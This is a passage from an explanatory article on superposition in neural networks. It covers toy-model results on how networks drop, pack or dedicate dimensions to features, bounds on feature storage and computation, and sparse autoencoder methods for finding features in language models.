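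*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies this limit, with exactly one active feature on every input, and derives an exact formula for the average error. For any larger p, interference from several active features can add up and distort the readings of both active and inactive features.

### Dropping, packing or dedicating a dimension

The toy network can drop a feature, pack it with others, or give it a dimension of its own. To see when each happens, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied p from 1 down to 0.01, and the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest error and averaged the rest.

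The on/off example gives a rough idea of what to expect. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I. Dropping the second gives a loss of Ip, dropping the first gives p, and packing both gives (1 + I)p². At p = 0.05, packing gives the lowest loss when I is between about 0.053 and 19. Below that range, dropping the second feature is best, and above it, dropping the first is best. At p = 0.3 the range shrinks to between about 0.43 and 2.3, and at p = 0.5 it disappears. The losses change smoothly, but the best arrangement changes abruptly where the two lowest losses are equal.

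The trained networks had the same three regions, with mostly sharp boundaries. Tom McGrath of DeepMind then solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the bias, and found a fourth possibility. When both features are important and often active, the best solution can give them nearly the same direction, with weights of about 0.71 each. The layer then stores roughly the sum of the two features, without distinguishing them. McGrath also found that one of the changes between arrangements is gradual, which explains a blurred area in the original results.

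Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain the three outcomes in terms of how a layer divides up its dimensions. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum includes the feature itself. Capacity is 1 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and they set it to 0 for a dropped feature. The capacities of all the features add up to at most d, so they behave like shares of a fixed budget. In the best allocation, every packed feature gains the same amount from a little extra capacity. A feature gets a full dimension if it would gain more than that even with a capacity of 1, and nothing if it would gain less even at zero.

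Packing is worthwhile only if capacity has diminishing returns. If each increase in a feature's capacity helps more than the last, the best allocation gives some features a full dimension and the others nothing. Scherlis and colleagues worked out when packing is optimal in a different toy model, whose task is to compute a weighted sum of its squared inputs. This depends on kurtosis (κ), a measure of how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. Packing can be optimal only if κ is above 3. The network then packs features whose importance is between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, where λ is a cut-off that depends on the number of dimensions and on the other features.

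A feature that equals +a or −a with total probability p, and is otherwise zero, has a kurtosis of 1/p. Packing therefore requires p to be below one third. At p = 0.05, the network packs features whose importance is between about a tenth of λ and λ. The exact boundary is specific to this model, but the same three outcomes appear in both models despite their different tasks and activation functions.

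### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 30 dimensions on 400 equally important features, to keep importance from affecting the packing. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them per dimension, but the number did not rise steadily. It stayed close to two over a wide range of feature frequencies, because the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

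The capacities of individual features also clustered at particular fractions, each of which matches a geometric shape:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

(A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees.) Several of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons would spread out on the surface of a sphere. The toy network's problem is similar when its features are equally important, because their directions must be arranged to interfere as little as possible.

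Large networks combined many small shapes in separate sets of dimensions. For instance, five features in three dimensions were arranged like five electrons on a sphere, with three in a triangle around the equator and one at each pole. The three features in the triangle shared two dimensions, so each had a capacity of 2/3. The two at the poles shared the third dimension, so each had a capacity of 1/2. If all five had shared the three dimensions equally, each would have had a capacity of 3/5. The triangle and the pair are at right angles, so they don't interfere with each other. Separate shapes also limit how many features can interfere at once.

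Changing how often one feature occurs can distort the shape formed by the features' directions, and eventually break it. Elhage and colleagues took five features whose directions formed a pentagon and varied how often one of them occurred. The other directions moved away from it when it became more frequent and closer to it when it became rarer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, it no longer had a direction, and the remaining four features formed two pairs with opposite directions.

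Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly a quirk of their toy model, and wrote that some of it seemed "too elegant to be true". Other results support their suspicion. In the model that Scherlis and colleagues studied, the best arrangement puts the packed features in one large group instead of many small shapes. In Redwood's replication, the boundaries between dropping a feature, packing it with others and giving it its own dimension look quite different with other activation functions. The finding that networks pack rare features is therefore much more general than the finding that the packed features form particular shapes.

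### What counts as superposition?

Saying that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions leaves open what it takes to represent a feature, since anyone can draw 1,000 directions in a plane. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a more exact definition, which Shi and colleagues adopt. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

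1. Interference: the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
2. Recoverability: a single decoder can read every feature in the set from the activation vector and explain at least a share 1 − ε of its variance, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance.

The interference condition depends on the angles between feature directions, so it excludes features at right angles that look mixed only because the axes are rotated. The recoverability condition excludes directions that overlap too much for the features to be recovered. In the example with two features in one dimension and p = 0.05, the decoder leaves 5.3% of the variance unexplained. The features are therefore in superposition if the tolerance is 6%, but that decoder isn't good enough if the tolerance is 5%.

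Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear if a linear decoder can recover the features well enough, and non-linear if only a non-linear decoder can. The example of two features in one dimension is non-linear superposition.

The definition doesn't require more features than dimensions. Two features in a layer of 100 neurons can meet both conditions if their directions aren't quite at right angles. Shi and colleagues therefore define a separate measure, the packing degree, as the largest number of features in superposition divided by the number of dimensions. A packing degree above 1 means the layer holds more readable features than it has dimensions. The packing degree depends on the decoder. In the example with two features in one dimension, it is 2 with a ReLU decoder if p is small enough for the tolerance, but 0 with a linear decoder if the tolerance is below one half.

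### Features that occur together

Most of the toy results assume that features occur independently, which real features don't. Elhage and colleagues also tested some simple cases of dependent features. When two features always occurred together, the network gave them directions at right angles if there was room, since they would otherwise interfere every time. With less room, it placed them side by side, and with less still, it merged them into one direction that stored their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, because their interference did no harm.

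In one experiment, six features formed three pairs whose members were always active together. When p was about 0.05 or lower, the network stored the six features in two dimensions as a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. As p rose, the network merged the two features in each pair, one pair after another. Above about 0.5, it kept only the directions in which the data varied most, as a linear network would.

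Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on real text. They split Wikipedia articles into 20-line chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words each chunk contained. Each word was a feature, so the researchers knew exactly what the network had to store, but the words still occurred together as they do in ordinary writing.

With such data, interference can help. In the extreme case, two words always occur together and can share one direction with a squared length of one half. When the words are present, the reading for each is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Half of each reading is interference from the other word, which exactly makes up for the direction being shorter than unit length. A linear readout is enough. If one word occurs alone, both readings are one half and the method fails, so it depends on how strongly the words are linked.

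In the trained networks, "December" contributed to the reading for "Christmas" in this way. The 12 months formed a circle, with seasonal words near the months they occur with. Words with related meanings formed clusters when the layer had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly during training, restored them.

Weight decay has this effect because directions must be longer when the network has to filter out interference. If a network stores n features and relies on the ReLU to separate them, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about n. If the data vary in only d independent ways, a linear arrangement can reproduce them with squared lengths that add up to d. For 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 with the ReLU and 1,000 with the linear arrangement.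 Real text only approximately meets the condition for the linear arrangement, so a network can combine the two methods, using helpful overlap between related words and a ReLU to remove the remaining interference.

A simpler experiment showed networks changing from one method to the other as the number of dimensions increased. Prieto and colleagues used 12 artificial features, each most strongly linked to its neighbours in a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network would. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. By 12 dimensions, it gave each feature its own direction at right angles to the rest.

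These results show that packing doesn't always push features as far apart as possible. Researchers have also found circles of months and clusters of related features in language models, which the older toy results gave no reason to expect. The word experiment shows that packing can produce such patterns, but its network only copies lists of words, so language models may form them for a different reason.

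### Proofs and larger networks

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves that packing is the better strategy in models close to the original. These models have no bias, and they replace the ReLU with an odd power m, such as the cube. If a network's directions are at right angles, the most it can reduce its error, compared with always outputting zero, is proportional to pd, where p is the probability that a feature is active and d is the number of dimensions. A linear network can do no better, however it arranges its directions. With overlapping directions and the power m, the best reduction is proportional to pd^m, provided that features are rare enough and there are more than d^m of them. For ten dimensions and a cube, ignoring constant factors, that is a reduction of 1,000p instead of 10p. The advantage of packing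 therefore depends on having a nonlinear function, but that function doesn't have to be a ReLU.

Superposition also doesn't require a network to store and read features along the same directions. *The Persian Rug* (2024) studies networks that learn separate matrices for storing and reading features. According to Ivanitskiy and colleagues' summary, all features in these networks end up responding about equally to their own signals, while the interference between features is small and averages zero.

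Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the original toy network with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow layers, some features had directions of roughly equal length, and the rest had directions of almost zero length. The network was therefore dropping some features and packing others together, even though all of them were equally important. It always kept more features than the layer had dimensions.

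As Guo and colleagues widened the layer, more features joined the first group, until the network stored all 10,000. A single feature is still either stored or not, as in the earlier picture of abrupt change, but the share of features that a large layer stores rises continuously with its width. When some features were more frequent than others, the network tended to store the frequent ones first, and it needed a wider layer to store every feature.

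Their theory treats interference as random noise from directions spread about as evenly as possible, rather than relying on specific shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedra. Its predictions closely match the number of features that the trained networks stored. According to the theory, the width a network needs to store every feature depends mainly on how many features are active at once, and only weakly on the total number of features.

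## How many features can a layer store, and how many can it compute with?

Guo and colleagues found a relationship between a layer's width and the number of features it can store that matches general theorems about high-dimensional spaces. Those theorems cover any choice of directions, whether or not a network could learn them. The exact width needed depends on how the next layer reads the features. Computing new features is harder than storing them and has much tighter limits.

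### Room for nearly orthogonal directions

In a plane, at most two directions can all be within 12 degrees of perpendicular to one another. This maximum grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and choosing directions at random is enough to find them. Suppose we toss a coin to set each of a direction's d entries to +1/√d or −1/√d, so that every direction has length 1. The overlap between two directions, meaning their dot product, is then an average of d random signs. Most of the positive and negative terms cancel, so the overlap is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions.

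Large overlaps are very rare. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, puts the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ at no more than 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than n²/2 pairs among n directions, so the chance that any pair overlaps by more than μ is below n² exp(−dμ²/2). If this number is 1 or less, some set of coin tosses must succeed. There is therefore room for at least

n = exp(dμ²/4)

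directions. Setting μ to 0.2 allows angles between about 78 and 102 degrees. The formula then gives about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and 485 million in 2,000.

When n is larger than d, the overlaps can't all be zero. For directions of length 1, Shi and colleagues give the lower bound

Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − d)/d

This follows from the n-by-n matrix of all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. Because the directions lie in d dimensions, at most d eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when d eigenvalues each equal n/d, giving n²/d. The squared diagonal entries contribute n, so the squares of the remaining entries add up to at least n(n − d)/d.

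For the pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. Each direction overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the other two. The squares of these four overlaps add up to 1.5, so the total over all five directions is 7.5. This equals the bound, so no arrangement of five unit directions in a plane has a smaller total.

Arranging directions carefully helps much less in large spaces. Random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, which is close to the minimum when there are many more directions than dimensions. For 22,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the expected total squared overlap is only about 5% above the lower bound.

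### Reading the features back

When several features are active, their overlaps with another feature's direction add up. In the worst case they all have the same sign, so k active features can cause interference of up to kμ. To keep this below a tolerance ε, we need overlaps of at most ε/k. Putting μ = ε/k into the formula above and solving for d gives

d = 4k² ln n / ε²

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng use this argument to show that a width of order k² log n is enough for one linear map to read every set of k active features. The linear map is a fixed list of weighted sums, one for each feature.

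Nonlinear methods can recover features from a smaller width. Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. One standard method takes all the lists of feature strengths that would produce the observed activation vector and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With suitable feature directions, including random ones, this method recovers every set of k active features out of n exactly from a width of order k log(n/k).

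Garg and colleagues prove that no linear map can come close to this. For features that are on or off, with k below √n, a layer needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(n/k). This holds even if the network stores and reads each feature along different directions.

The proof starts from a matrix that records how strongly each feature's reading responds to every feature, scaled so that each reading responds to its own feature with strength 1. Its rank (the number of independent rows) is at most d. Noga Alon proved that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every large enough group of features must include a pair with interference above 1/k. For a million features and k = 50, a group of about 5,000 is large enough.

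Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then shows that there must be so many such pairs that at least one feature's reading responds by more than 1/k to at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign. If those k features are active together, they shift the reading by more than 1, the amount the feature itself would shift it, so no cutoff reliably indicates whether the feature is on.

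Adding a bias and a ReLU to each reading doesn't lower this bound, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two readings. In the earlier example with two features in one dimension, the ReLU reduced the average error, but when only one feature was on, a cutoff on a linear reading would have identified it just as well.

The k² in these results comes from the worst sets of features, whose overlaps all have the same sign. In a random set, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so interference grows like √k instead of k. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a linear map with a bias and a ReLU can identify the active features in almost all sets of up to order d/log n features. For random Gaussian directions, they guarantee success on every set only up to order √(d/log n) features.

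The table compares these results for a million features with 50 active at once. It uses natural logarithms and leaves out all constants.

| Method | Sets of active features | Order of width | n = 1,000,000, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | All | k ln(n/k) | 500 |
| Linear map and cutoff | Almost all | k ln n | 690 |
| Linear map and cutoff, necessary | All | (k²/ln k) ln(n/k) | 6,300 |
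| Linear map and cutoff, sufficient | All | k² ln n | 35,000 |

The constants can matter a great deal. If we keep them in the formula for d and set ε to one half, the width comes out at about 553,000, which is barely packing at all for a million features. For random directions and random sets, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, work out the constant. A linear map with one shared cutoff needs a width of about

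k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln n))²

which is 3,200 in this example, or about 300 features per dimension. The formula is exact only in the limit of large k. Real inputs probably fall somewhere between random and worst-case sets: related features occur together more often than chance, but training can choose directions that suit the sets that actually occur.

### Stored linearly but not readable linearly

At widths that are enough for sparse optimisation but not for a linear map, the activation vector is still a sum of feature directions and still determines exactly which features are active. But no single linear map can read them all for every input. The first part of the linear representation hypothesis, storage as a sum, can therefore hold when the second part, recovery by a linear map, does not. This matters inside a network because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums. It can pick out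 a linearly readable feature in one step, whereas sparse optimisation involves a search over possible combinations.

Storage directions can also overlap heavily without making features hard to read. Suppose a layer stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.71, 0.71), only 45 degrees apart. Multiplying by (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", while multiplying by (0, 1.41) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". Both readings are exact because each reading direction is at right angles to the other feature's storage direction.

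This trick can't remove all interference once there are more features than dimensions, but Garg and colleagues give another construction that works in that case. They start with nearly orthogonal directions, add the same long vector to every storage direction, and add a different long vector to every reading direction. All the storage directions then point almost the same way, and each is almost at right angles to its own reading direction. The width needed is still of order k² log n, with a larger constant. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1, this can't happen, and the features are nearly orthogonal as usual. Researchers who measure only the angles between storage directions could therefore misjudge how easily a network can read its features.

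### Counting bits

Overlapping directions let a layer represent more possible features without increasing the amount of information it can carry. A neuron with 16 distinguishable levels carries at most 4 bits, so d such neurons carry at most 4d bits, regardless of which directions represent features. With unlimited precision there would be no limit, so any capacity given in bits depends on an assumed level of precision or noise.

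Sparsity makes the message short. If a million on/off features could occur in any combination, specifying which were on would take a million bits, or 250,000 neurons with 16 levels each. If exactly 50 are on, there are "1,000,000 choose 50" possible sets, and specifying one takes only 782 bits. In principle, 196 such neurons could hold the message. If each active feature also has one of 16 strengths, specifying the strengths adds 200 bits.

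The message takes roughly k log₂(n/k) bits, which is 714 here. The width needed for sparse optimisation has the same form, so it is roughly proportional to the length of the message. A linear map that works for every set needs many more dimensions than the message requires, but the extra width makes the features simpler to read.

Communications engineers use the same idea in sparse superposition codes. The sender adds together a few vectors from a long list, and the choice of vectors encodes the message. One version, in *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size* (2010), splits the list into L sections of B vectors and takes one from each, which conveys L log₂ B bits. Fifty sections of 20,000 vectors each give 714 bits again.

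However, the receiver needs the whole list to decode the message, and a network has to store that list in its weights. Reading a million features from 3,200 dimensions takes a million directions of 3,200 numbers each, or 3.2 billion weights. If the next layer has 3,200 neurons, it can compute only 3,200 weighted sums, so it can't unpack every feature and work on each separately.

### A limit on computing new features

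Hidden layers have to produce new features as well as carry old ones. For instance, a layer might combine "is in French" and "is a question" into "is a question in French". *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) analyzes how many such combinations a network can compute if it stores both the old and the new features in superposition.

The limit comes from counting the information the weights must hold. In the simplest case, the network takes in N features and must send them out in a different order without combining them. For example, feature 1 might leave along the direction for feature 7. There are N! possible orders, and a network with a fixed design needs different weights for each one, so the weights must be able to hold at least log₂(N!) bits, which is roughly N log₂ N. The same argument applies to a list of N pairwise combinations, because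 the list can also come in N! orders.

A layer with 1,000 neurons and a million 16-bit weights has 16 million bits, enough to specify any ordering of up to about 875,000 features. More generally, if the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed, a network with d neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of d²/log d new features. The limit on how many features a layer can store grows exponentially with d, if the number active at once is fixed.

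The limit on computation holds for any activation function, even if the network is allowed to give wrong answers on a fixed share of the test inputs below half. But it applies to a network design that must be able to compute every list in the family. Shi and colleagues point out that a particular list can need far fewer resources. A network that has to learn many unrelated combinations probably faces something close to Adler and Shavit's problem, while one that learns a regular pattern may not.

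Adler and Shavit also construct networks that nearly reach the limit, computing N pairwise combinations with on the order of √N log N neurons when at most two input features are active. With k active, the required width grows by a factor that includes k2ᵏ, which is about 56 quadrillion for k = 50. The construction therefore shows that the limit is nearly exact for extremely sparse inputs, but it isn't a practical design for inputs with 50 active features.

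### Computing with shared neurons

The obvious way to compute "A and B" is to give the pair its own neuron, ReLU(A + B − 1), which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. Doing this for every pair of 1,000 features takes 499,500 neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues share neurons among pairs instead. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so a neuron is active when at least two of its features are on. To read "A and B", they average the outputs of the neurons connected to both A and B.

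Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each has a 5% chance of being connected to any given feature. About 25 neurons are then connected to both members of a typical pair. If features A, B and C are on and all the others are off, the average readings are as follows:

| Reading | Correct value | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.05 |
| A and D | 0 | 0.10 |
| D and E | 0 | 0.007 |

The reading for "A and B" is slightly too high because a few of its neurons are also connected to C. Some of the neurons for "A and D" are connected to B or C, so they become active even though D is off. Individual readings vary around these averages, by about 0.06 for a pair like A and D. A cutoff of 0.5 still gives the right answer for nearly all pairs. The layer computes about 50 combinations per neuron.

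Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active features, the required width grows only as a power of log n if each input feature has its own unit, and roughly as √n if the inputs are in superposition. These results describe what happens as n becomes very large, and the formulas can give huge values at realistic sizes. The proof uses (log n)⁸, which Shi and colleagues calculate is about 25 billion for a million features.

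A width of √n for about n²/2 combinations is consistent with Adler and Shavit's limit, because Hänni and colleagues fix the task in advance as all possible pairs and don't count the weights needed to read out each combination. Li, Jiang and colleagues show how much this omission can matter. With a million features, 50 of them active at random, their formula gives a width of about 9,300 for reading every pairwise combination directly from the stored features, compared with 3,200 for reading the features themselves. But each of the 500 billion combinations needs its own readout unit, so the number of units is a much bigger obstacle here than the width of the stored vector.

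Hänni and colleagues prove that even a layer with random weights, if it is wide enough, lets a suitable linear readout recover every pairwise combination of features. So finding "French and a question" with a probe in a trained network is not by itself evidence that training created the combination.

Networks with many layers also have to stop errors from building up. A cutoff in one layer may separate "on" from "off" by too small a margin for the next layer to combine two such features. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with correcting layers that move each reading back towards 0 or 1. By their estimate, a network of width d can then imitate a logic circuit of width about d^1.5, on all but a negligible share of inputs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts this with Adler and Shavit's networks, which apply cutoffs after every stage and reach nearly d².

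### Does training find such solutions?

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, though there is some evidence that it can. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute values of sparse inputs, and found that it shared neurons among features. According to Adler and Shavit, later work found one of their techniques, which sends both members of a pair to the same set of neurons, in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

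The most closely examined case is a toy model called compressed computation, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 100 inputs, most of them zero on any given example, and must apply a ReLU to each one using 50 hidden neurons. A network that gave one neuron each to 50 inputs and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 0.0833 per input, after dividing by the chance that an input is nonzero. The trained network had a lower error, so it appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

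Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace the advantage to an unintended part of the task. The original model stored its inputs along random, nearly orthogonal directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried them straight to the output. Small overlaps between the directions leaked each input into the outputs for other inputs. The hidden neurons therefore had to correct this leakage as well as compute the ReLUs. In effect, their target was

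y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the corrections.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. When they removed M from a network trained with it and continued training, the error immediately rose to that of the simple solution. Making M larger improved the result up to a point, and random matrices worked about as well as the original. The directions that the neurons read and wrote lay mostly in a 50-dimensional space determined by M. These results are strong evidence that the corrections produced the advantage, although they don't fully explain how. Bhagat and colleagues also built a set of weights from M alone, which beat the simple solution by less than the trained network did.

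Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the residual connection and changed the error measure used in training. (Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) With squared error, the network again learned only 50 of the 100 features, but with the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Other powers from 2.5 to 8 had the same effect.

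Higher powers of the error favour sharing because they penalise large errors more heavily. Suppose a network can either get one feature right and have an error of 1 on another, or have an error of 0.8 on both. With squared error, the totals are 1 and 1.28, so ignoring one feature is better. With fourth powers, they are 1 and about 0.82, so sharing is better.

The network trained on fourth powers gave each feature a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belonged to the codes of 10 to 12 features. To test whether these codes identified the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one feature to the neurons in another feature's code. They tested pairs of features whose codes had the same length, and in every pair the strongest output switched to the second feature. They also replaced the trained weights with a simplified version that used the same codes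 and only three adjustable numbers. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for the solution that ignores half the features.

This is good evidence that the modified model computes in superposition, and it is compatible with the finding that the original model did not. The codes resemble the random subsets that Hänni and colleagues proposed, although the task uses continuous values instead of on/off features. Training doesn't always produce such sparse codes. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model trained to combine every pair.

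The lack of a ReLU after the output weights may help explain why squared error was not enough in the compressed-computation model. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, that ReLU removes negative interference. Without it, interference remains in the outputs for inactive features. The network trained on fourth powers limits this interference by making all its outputs smaller than the correct values. Whether sharing neurons helps therefore depends on sparsity, the form of the output and the measure of error, and language models differ from this toy model in the last two.

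## Do trained networks pack their features this way?

Elhage and colleagues knew that their toy networks were packing features because they had chosen the features themselves. Nobody has a list of the features in a network trained on text or photographs, so researchers can't directly count them or measure the angles between their directions. They have to estimate the features from the activations and then check how good the estimates are.

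A network can have mixed neurons without packing its features, because rotated axes can also produce them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes another cause of mixed neurons. Suppose a text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, each followed by its own token, and a network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron turns on only for the first feature, the network predicts that feature's token perfectly but is left with three equally likely tokens the rest of the time. Its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two of the features, the network is always left with two equally likely tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though later layers cannot recover which of its two features was present.

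Bricken and colleagues ran into this problem. They trained language models to keep very few neurons active at once, which removed superposition but didn't produce neurons with clear meanings, so they separated the features after training instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most common tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that learns from the activations of the first. It works in four steps:

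1. Run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activation vector h at one layer for each token.
2. From each h, compute m numbers, z₁ to zₘ, one for each candidate feature. Researchers call the candidates latents, and usually make m much larger than the number of dimensions.
3. Rebuild the activation vector as a sum of m learned directions, each scaled by its number. The set of directions is the dictionary.
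4. Adjust the weights so that the rebuilt vector is close to the original and few of the numbers are above zero.

In the version that Bricken and colleagues used,

zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ·(h − c) + aᵢ)

ĥ = c + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ

where uᵢ is the list of weights that reads latent i, vᵢ is its direction, and c and aᵢ are learned constants. Training minimises the average of

L = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

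The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. Every direction has length 1, because training could otherwise make the penalty negligible by lengthening the directions and shrinking the numbers.

The example of three colours in a plane shows why the penalty can uncover packed features. Suppose only one colour is active at a time, always at strength 1. A dictionary of the three colour directions rebuilds every input exactly, with a total activity of 1. A dictionary with directions both ways along each neuron's axis is also exact, but green lies at (−0.5, 0.87), so rebuilding it takes 0.5 of one direction and 0.87 of another, a total of 1.37. Blue takes the same total, so the penalty is lower overall with the colour directions.

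The penalty also makes the numbers too small. For a latent with the right direction and a correct strength of 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. Many newer designs limit activity in other ways. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps only the k largest numbers for each input and sets the rest to zero.

Shi and colleagues list five assumptions behind the method: features are linear, each has a single direction, only a few are active at once, each can be found within one layer, and the activations determine the directions uniquely. The first three come from the toy picture of packing. The researcher chooses the number of latents, m, and training produces that many whether or not the assumptions hold, so the size of a dictionary doesn't show how many features the network has.

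The reading step is deliberately weak. It is a linear map followed by a ReLU, which is close to what an MLP layer can do. Bricken and colleagues worried that a more powerful method, such as sparse optimisation, would find features that the network itself couldn't use.

### Six levels of claim

A researcher who announces a "French feature" might mean several different things. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim:

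| Level | Claim | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The activations carry some information about the feature | A probe beats a guess that ignores the activations |
| Accessibility | A given type of decoder reads the feature to a given accuracy | A probe of that type reaches the accuracy |
| Identification | The method has found the feature's own direction | Comparison with known directions |
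| Functional substitution | The network behaves the same with rebuilt activations | Loss after the replacement |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | Removing or strengthening the feature |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the effects of changes it wasn't fitted to | New interventions |

Meeting a higher level does not guarantee meeting the ones below it. For example, a rebuilt vector can preserve a network's behaviour even if the directions in the dictionary are wrong. Packing requires more accessible features than the layer has dimensions, and researchers also need identification to know that they are counting distinct features.

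### From word senses to a language model

Dictionary methods are older than the toy models of superposition, and Barez and colleagues trace them to decades of work on sparse coding. An early application to learned meanings used word embeddings, which give each word a single vector based on the words that occur near it. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) proved, for a simple model of how text is produced, that the vector of a word with several meanings is approximately an average of the vectors its separate meanings would have had, weighted by how often each occurs.

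They tested this by choosing random pairs of words, replacing both words in each pair with one made-up word throughout a body of text, and learning a vector for each made-up word. With ten pairs, the learned vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to the predicted ones, where 1 means the same direction. When made-up words replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still above 0.7.

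Arora and colleagues looked for about 2,000 directions in a 300-dimensional space of real word embeddings, such that each word's vector was roughly a sum of at most five of them. The five directions for "tie" lay near words for clothing, league seasons, drawn matches, electrical cables and opera singers. The opera direction looks like a mistake, and they say the last one or two directions found for a word are often mistakes. This is good evidence that learned vectors can hold several meanings as a sum, but a word embedding is a fixed entry in a table, not a hidden layer's activation in response to a text.

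Bricken and colleagues studied such activations in a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and focused on the one with 4,096. Of its latents, 168 were never active on 100 million examples, and another 292 were active less than once per million tokens. The remaining 3,636 were active more often.

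One of the researchers then rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activity, since a mixed neuron can look clean if he inspects only its strongest responses. The ratings covered 412 sets of examples from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, on a scale where he considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

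One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The latent's direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracked the latent most closely responded to a mixture of other languages. Packing theory predicts that languages can share neurons with little interference because they rarely occur together.

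Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from different random weights and fitted a separate dictionary to it. The median latent from the first transformer had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match from the second, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This suggests that the latents reflect something the two networks share, although both learned from the same data.

Replacing the layer's activations with the rebuilt ones raised the model's loss by 21% of the amount that removing the layer's output did. With the largest dictionary, the rise was 5.5% of that amount.

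### Larger models and what the dictionaries leave out

Researchers have since built far larger dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, 7% of which never became active, and a dictionary of 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million of which became active. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. Its creators warn that many of its latents probably overlap, and that finding 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features. Most published figures come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they may not describe the newest systems.

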